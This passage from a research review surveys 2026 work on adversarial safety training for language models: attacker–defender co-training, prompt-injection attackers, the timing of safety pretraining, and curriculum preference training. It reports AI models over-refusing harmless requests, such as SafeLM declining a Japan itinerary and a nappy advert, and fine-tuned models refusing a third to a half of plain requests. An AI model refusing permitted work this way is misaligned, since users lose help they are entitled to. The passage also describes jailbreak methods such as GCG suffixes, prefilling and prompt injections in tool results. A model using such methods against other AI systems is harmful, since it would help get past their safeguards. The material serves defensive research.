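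To find out what an adaptive attacker contributes, they trained another Qwen defender against an attacker that had learned only the correct output format and never improved. They also removed two other parts of the method in turn:

| Version | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
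| Scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against a fixed attacker cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 16.6%, and training the attacker as well halved that rate. The judge's comparisons and the averaging mattered more than the attacker's progress. The ablation covers safety and general ability but not compliance, so it does not show whether the adaptive attacker made the defender more cautious.

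### Why a weak attacker teaches little

Image classifiers can benefit from weak attacks early in training. For language models, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for the opposite, with an attacker that is already strong when co-training begins.

AdvGRPO first trains an attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1. It then trains the attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns for ten steps. On harmful goals, the defender earns more reward when its reply is less useful to the attacker, and on harmless requests it earns more when its reply is more helpful. The attacker does not disguise the harmless requests, but the defender still practises on ones that resemble harmful requests, because they come from WildJailbreak's plain set, which imitates the form of harmful requests.

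As in the training on maths problems, the model writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. An output with reward rᵢ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σᵣ its standard deviation. Suppose the defender writes eight replies, and a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe one 0. If two are unsafe, the six safe replies get an A of about 0.6 and the two unsafe ones about −1.7. If the attack is so weak that all eight are safe, every reward equals the average, A is zero and the defender learns nothing from the prompt.

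Ordinary Qwen and Llama models have already had safety training, so an untrained attacker rarely fools them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender then dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Removing the attacker's safeguards is not enough to prevent this. With a single prompt, a Llama model without safeguards drew harmful replies from GPT-4.1 on only 14% of goals, while a trained 7-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 72.5%.

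They tested the value of training the attacker first by repeating co-training with three random seeds. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Version | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |

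Safety was worse on every test without the early training, but the comparison used only three seeds. On WildJailbreak, the averages differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 10, so chance alone could explain the difference. XSTest compliance barely changed. The early training therefore seems to improve safety without making the defender refuse more of XSTest's questions.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, but it also lowered the defender's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 95.6% to 88.8%. XSTest compliance fell from 95.6% to 93.6%, which is within the variation between seeds.

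### Practice with disguised harmless requests

A third project with separate models, Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, complicates the case for a strong early attacker. They also trained the attacker first, on worked examples of rewriting. These included attacks in 20 styles and 20,000 harmless requests disguised as attacks. Attacker and defender then took turns learning, with rewards like Self-RedTeam's and equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

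| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak harmless answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Trained attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method was the least safe of the four trained versions on WildJailbreak's attacks, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. Here, training the attacker and letting it keep learning made the defender less cautious but also somewhat less robust.

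The attacker's early training may explain the difference from AdvGRPO. An attacker that disguises harmless requests well gives the defender practice in answering them. With an untrained attacker, harmful and harmless requests are probably easier to tell apart by style, so the defender can earn its reward by reacting to style, and it then fails on better disguises. The table doesn't test this explanation directly, and each row may reflect a single run.

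The version trained without an attacker did best of the five on XSTest, answering almost every question, but it refused half of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Testing on XSTest alone would have missed this excessive caution.

### Comparing each method with its own starting point

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, but they copied the scores for the latter two from Paulus and colleagues. In that comparison, AdvGRPO's defender scores 95.6% on XSTest and AdvGame's scores 81.2%, an apparent advantage of 14 points for AdvGRPO. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-7B, but Paulus and colleagues measured 82.4% for the original model, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 95.6%. Relative to these baselines, AdvGame lost about one point and AdvGRPO lost none.

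The next table gives each method's effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The score before each arrow is the original model's, from the same group's tests. Several groups tested Self-RedTeam.

| Method | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak harmless answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, its designers' test | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, separate-adapter paper's test | 89.7% → 72.6% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 91.2% → 88.8% |
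| Self-RedTeam, AdvGame paper's test | 69.6% → 41.1% | 100% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, MAGIC paper's test | 70.1% → 44.2% | 99.2% → 98.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% |
| Separate adapters | 89.7% → 75.6% | 99.2% → 98.8% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
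| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |

The original model's XSTest score differs by up to 13 points between groups, which is more than any method changed it. The groups used different judges, some of which checked for refusals and others for harm. The comparison is only approximate, even when each method is measured against its own starting point.

The methods that removed more attack success generally lost more compliance. Self-RedTeam and the separate adapters left more than half of the original attack success in place and lowered compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless requests by at most two points. MAGIC, AdvGRPO and AdvGame removed much more attack success and lowered compliance by between 2 and 10 points. AdvGame ended with the lowest attack success of these three, while MAGIC lost the least compliance for each point of attack success it removed. AdvGame's sharp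 loss of compliance on Llama shows that results on one model are a poor guide to results on another. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with Self-RedTeam's public code, its compliance on WildJailbreak also fell sharply, from 98.8% to 72.8%. Liu and colleagues had reported a fall of only 5 points for the same model and method.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Co-training exposes the defender only to the attacks the attacker finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, and they suspect this is why their defender remained weak against DAN. They tried two known remedies that keep word choice varied. One made the attacks slightly more diverse but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

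Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing in November with a different defender, Phi-4-mini. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and an embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For goal b, d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of attacks after u updates to the attacker. The measure of retained diversity is

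$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A diversity of 1 means the attacks are as varied as those of the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, diversity was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. In two of the runs, it first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 and then fell, so a short experiment could have suggested that co-training makes attacks more varied.

The attacker kept getting more effective as its range of attacks narrowed. During training, its median success rate against the current defender rose from 4% to 40%, and the share of groups with any difference in reward rose from 39% to 89%. The arithmetic above also applies to the attacker. If each attack has a 4% chance of success, about half of all groups of 16 contain no successes, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

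Over-refusal rose by 3.6, 0 and 1.8 percentage points in the three runs. The test used only 56 harmless prompts, so these increases amount to two, zero and one additional refusals. The prompts were also ordinary instructions, which models are much less likely to refuse wrongly than XSTest's questions or WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

Liu and colleagues report that self-play keeps attacks diverse. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. This is compatible with Tava's finding that co-training narrows attacks, because Tava compares the trained attacker with its untrained self. Co-training could narrow attacks, but less than training against a fixed defender would. The rewards also differed. Tava's attacker was rewarded only for success, while Self-RedTeam's also had to disguise harmless requests.

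OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes an attacker that trains against a varied population of defenders that learn at the same time, so it has to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This is the reverse of training one robot against several adversaries. The attacks are prompt injections, like those Google trained Gemini to ignore. The attacker may alter only one tool response, such as a search result, or a small number of non-crucial files, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. OpenAI used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions to train each production model since GPT-5.2.

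The defenders earn reward both for resisting the attack and for completing the user's original task, so a defender that stops working whenever it reads something suspicious loses part of its reward on every attacked task. In the games built on harmful requests, by contrast, refusal is often the correct reply, so developers need separate harmless requests to penalize excessive caution.

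## When should safety training begin, and in what order should examples come?

In co-training, the attacks change because an attacker keeps learning. Developers can also keep the training examples the same and change only when the model sees them. They can add safety data at the start of pretraining or later, and they can sort examples by difficulty. Researchers tested both approaches on language models in 2026 and found some large gains in safety, but most did little testing of how the models handled harmless requests.

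### Three starting points in pretraining

In January 2026, Sam and colleagues published the most direct test of timing. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety data entered the mix. The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which had used it from the first token and cut attack success on standard tests from 38.8% to 8.4%.

To prepare the training data, a language model rewrites harmful web pages so that they keep the facts but explain the danger. It turns the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request, says why and sometimes offers a safe alternative. A special marker also appears at random positions in harmful text, so the model being trained learns to predict the marker wherever the content is dangerous.

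Sam and colleagues trained three models, introducing all this at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, each model saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering out harmful material.

They generated replies in two ways. With top-k sampling, a standard method, the model writes one token at a time and picks each at random from the ten most likely candidates, favouring the likelier ones. The other method, SafeBeam, keeps ten partial replies in progress. It checks the probability the model assigns to the harmful-text marker coming next in each one, then drops the half with the highest probabilities. For example, SafeBeam is likely to drop a partial reply with a 30% chance of being followed by the marker and continue one with a 1% chance.

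The best starting point depended on the decoding method:

| Test | Safest start with top-k | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school maths | 20% | 0% |
| Suffixes found by GCG | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, included refusals. Fine-tuning on the maths problems tested whether the safeguards would survive harmless training, which often weakens them. Timing made the clearest difference in this test. After pretraining, the model that never received the safety data was the least safe with top-k sampling.

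Sam and colleagues conclude that developers should add safety data early. But under standard decoding, starting at 0% was not the safest choice at any of the three stages. They suggest that a model may benefit from learning general knowledge from safe text first.

The amount of safety data also varied. The model that started at 0% trained on the altered mix for 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for the one that started at 60%. More safety examples usually make a model safer, so quantity probably doesn't explain why a middle start did better under top-k. It could explain why SafeBeam worked better with an early start, because SafeBeam relies on the marker and an early start gives the model more marked text to learn from.

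The GCG result is a reason for caution about SafeBeam. A model trained on the safety data from the beginning did best on ordinary harmful requests but was clearly easier to break with optimised suffixes than models that started on it midway. The suffixes were also not designed to defeat SafeBeam, since GCG searched only for text that made the model begin its reply with "Sure". An attacker who knew about the marker could also search for text that made the model give the marker a low probability.

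To measure over-refusal, Sam and colleagues used requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and counted partial refusals as refusals. Starting safety training earlier made models comply slightly more often under top-k sampling but refuse slightly more often under SafeBeam, although the answers they did give under SafeBeam were more helpful. These results are weak evidence of how models treat harmless requests that look dangerous, because Alpaca contains few of them.

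Each pretraining run took about a week on 32 processors. The attack results come from repeatedly sampling replies, without repeating the pretraining, so some of the differences between starting points may be due to chance.

### A model that checks its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that the content of safety data matters as well as its timing. They show why filtering can fail using a small artificial world of invented drugs and effects, in which a model may say what a drug does but must not name a drug that causes a given harm. After training without any text that named drugs for harmful purposes, the model still gave forbidden answers to 31% of requests when the attacker supplied the first word of its reply. It had inferred them from harmless statements about side effects. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero but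 also reduced accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%.

Their alternative, safety reflection pretraining, inserts a short verdict after every stretch of up to 100 words. A small classifier labels the preceding text as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. The end-of-document token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The same verdicts appear in the assistant's replies during later training. In one test, an attacker forced the model to start giving instructions for breaking into a car. The model finished the sentence, labeled it unsafe and stopped.

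Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and compared versions that learned the verdicts at different stages. The table shows the share of attacks that got a harmful reply. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

| Verdicts used in | GCG, first request set | GCG, second request set | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
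| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Later training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Early training by itself gave no protection against these attacks. Before any instruction tuning, the verdicts cut harmful completions on a separate test from 9.9% to 2.9%, but ordinary instruction tuning, which contains no verdicts, then seems to have removed this effect. Most of the protection came from later training, and pretraining cut the remaining failures by about half or more.

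The habit also lasted longer under harmful fine-tuning when the model had learned it in pretraining. That result assumes the provider can mix 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and prompt the model for a verdict at the start of each reply. Without these measures, attack success after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

Spacing verdicts 200 words apart instead of 100 made a smaller model more vulnerable, raising GCG's success rate on the first request set from 4.4% to 29.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in the later part of pretraining, which would save computing time, but they did not test this.

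### Refusing a trip to Japan

Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the public model from *Safety Pretraining*, and found that it refused some innocent requests. When a user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in the style of Shakespeare and without commas, SafeLM declined, saying that the style was culturally inappropriate for such a trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for a comfortable nappy, saying that it could not promote children's products.

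Neither request contains an alarming word, so the usual explanation for over-refusal, a resemblance to harmful prompts, does not fit well. Both combine a simple task with an unusual style or format. On IFEval, which tests instructions like these, SafeLM scored 13%, compared with 27% for the ordinary model and 28% for the model with verdicts. Li and colleagues attribute SafeLM's low score to severe over-refusal.

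The gap was smaller on 300 Alpaca requests. A grader judged 89% of SafeLM's replies helpful, compared with 94% for the ordinary model and 96% for the model with verdicts. SafeLM gave 15 fewer helpful replies than the ordinary model, which gave seven fewer than the model with verdicts. SafeLM also had different instruction tuning and about six times as much pretraining, so its refusals can't be attributed to introducing safety data too early.

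Adding verdicts in pretraining may make a model too cautious with harmless text, though Li and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless lookalikes. In their classification results, the share of unsafe replies that the model recognised rose from 80% to 91%, but false alarms also rose, from about 2% to 5% of its unsafe verdicts. Each false alarm cuts off a harmless reply. False alarms would make up a larger share of unsafe verdicts in everyday use, where unsafe text is much rarer than in the test.

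### Sorting preference data from easy to hard

After pretraining, developers can also choose the order of the safety examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. DPO's loss has the same form as AdvGame's defender loss, with the starting model as the reference.

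The preference data first needed cleaning. In one popular collection, 82% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because annotators had marked only the safer of two bad answers. In another, 87% of the rejected replies were safe, because annotators had marked down refusals as unhelpful. Cleaning left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

To rank a pair, Kumar and colleagues let the untrained model answer the prompt and compare its answer ŷ with the safe reply y₊ and the unsafe reply y₋:

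$$m=\cos\left(e_{\hat y},\,e_{y_+}\right)-\cos\left(e_{\hat y},\,e_{y_-}\right)$$

Here e is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe reply and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the margin m is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are reversed, m is −0.5 and the pair is hard. The score is rough because it depends on one sampled answer and on an embedding model that was not built to judge safety.

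The method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by margin and splits them into three equal buckets. It trains on the easiest bucket first, then the middle one, then the hardest. Within each bucket, it draws examples from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows. At step t of T, the pool contains this fraction of the bucket:

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2},\qquad c_0=0.01$$

The pool includes half of the bucket after a quarter of the steps and 71% after half of them, so it adds harder pairs more slowly over time. At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference. Because the loss measures change from the reference, this update renews the training signal for further improvement.

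### How much of the gain comes from order?

Kumar and colleagues used three models whose safeguards had been removed, which made it easier to see what the new training taught. They repeated each run with three seeds. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply, averaged over three test sets unlike the training data:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
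|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Compared with standard DPO, the full method reduced harmful replies by 13.6 percentage points and lowered average attack success across five kinds of jailbreak from 37.4% to 20.9%. Three of the five searched for new attacks against each trained model, so the gain is not limited to prompts written in advance. The gain was smallest for PAIR on Llama, where the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

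Order alone accounts for only part of the improvement. Training in a fixed easy-to-hard order uses every pair equally often and gained about 4 points. The growing pool gained almost 10, but it also uses easy pairs more often, because they are available from the start and the hardest are added only at the end. If the algorithm draws evenly from the pool, three-quarters of the draws come from the easier half of the data and only about 1% from the hardest tenth. Some of the benefit may therefore come from nearly skipping the hardest pairs, a few of which may be mislabelled. Drawing easy pairs just as often, but in random order, would separate the effect of order from that of frequency.

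The gain also varied with the data. In single runs on a noisier set of 45,175 pairs, Staged-Competence cut Qwen's rate of harmful replies from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%.

### Near-zero refusals on one test

Kumar and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest. After Staged-Competence, Llama refused 0.3% of the test's harmless questions, Qwen 0% and Yi 1.1%, compared with 0.1%, 0% and 1.6% after standard DPO. The curriculum therefore made the models safer without making them more cautious on this test, but their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1 to 3 points.

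These refusal rates are very low for models trained mostly on harmful prompts. The starting models had lost their safeguards and refused little, so they could undergo some safety training before over-refusal became a problem. The safe replies also came from existing conversations, so they probably did not all open with the same apology, a pattern that Kim and Kim found especially damaging.

XSTest can miss caution towards requests built like attacks, as it did in the MAGIC experiments. Staged-Competence may have made the models more cautious towards such requests, and Kumar and colleagues ran no test that would show this.

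Most developers would apply the method to a model that already has safeguards. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the original versions of the three models, which had little room for improvement. Llama improved most, with harmful replies falling from 6.7% to 3.8% on one test set. They report no refusal rates for these versions, although a model that already refuses readily is most likely to become too cautious.

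### Training on a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took the opposite approach in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* and trained on the hardest prompts. They ran the test that Kumar and colleagues left out and found severe damage.

Gupta and colleagues gave two Llama models 5,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each. They classified each reply by a vote of three safety classifiers and used the share of harmful replies as the prompt's difficulty score. They kept only prompts on which the model failed in some but not all of its replies, the same condition that gives a maze level a learnability above zero. The larger model had 2,388 such prompts. It resisted 2,607 others every time and failed every time on five.

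For each remaining prompt, the model learned to imitate one of its own safe replies. One version trained on the hardest half of the prompts, starting with the hardest, another trained on a random half, and a control trained on the same number of ordinary requests. "Hardest" is relative, since the easiest prompts in that half had succeeded against the larger model only about 9% of the time.

Two more versions alternated the attack prompts with an equal number of harmless requests written to look like attacks, and paired each harmless request with a helpful answer from the model itself.

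| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hardest half, with harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
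| Llama-3-8B | Random half, with harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hardest half, with harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random half, with harmless | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,300 attack prompts made both models refuse most requests that looked like attacks and about a third to a half of plainly harmless ones. A random half of the prompts increased refusals almost as much, so choosing the hardest prompts was not the cause. The control version refused far less, which also rules out fine-tuning in general.

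The disguised harmless requests reversed much of the increase in unnecessary refusals. On the larger model, adding them to the hardest half cut refusals of such requests from 84% to 49%, while attack success rose by 3 points. The versions without harmless requests still block more attacks, so which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Gupta and colleagues, however, describe the mixed versions as strictly better trade-offs.

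Difficulty mattered more once the harmless requests were included. On the larger model, training on the hardest half allowed 2.8 fewer successes per 100 attacks than training on the random half, but led to 19 more refusals per 100 disguised harmless requests. If the two kinds of request are equally common, that is about seven wrongful refusals for every harmful answer prevented, compared with about four on the smaller model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that very hard prompts teach the model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a wider range of attacks teaches finer distinctions. Each version was trained with only one seed.

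One proposed schedule starts with disguised harmless requests and gradually adds harder attacks. Nobody has yet reported whether it would reduce refusals. The researchers who proposed it kept the ratio at one to one throughout in their own mixed versions.

### Why an easy start can help here but not in co-training

Kumar and colleagues found that starting with easy examples works well in DPO training, whereas in AdvGRPO, training the attacker before co-training seemed to produce a safer defender. The two results are compatible because the methods use easy examples differently. DPO trains on pairs of replies, and its loss keeps raising the probability of the safe reply relative to the other even when the model already favors the safe one, so the model still learns from easy pairs. AdvGRPO's defender, by contrast, learns little from attacks it already resists.

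The order of a sorted dataset also goes out of date as the model improves. Both May 2026 projects scored every example once, using the model as it was before training. A prompt that fooled that model half of the time may later stop working entirely, yet it keeps its place in the order. A developer could rescore the examples between stages, but this would require sampling more replies. Even then, the model would train only on attacks already in the collection, while a live attacker can look for weaknesses that remain after the last round of training.
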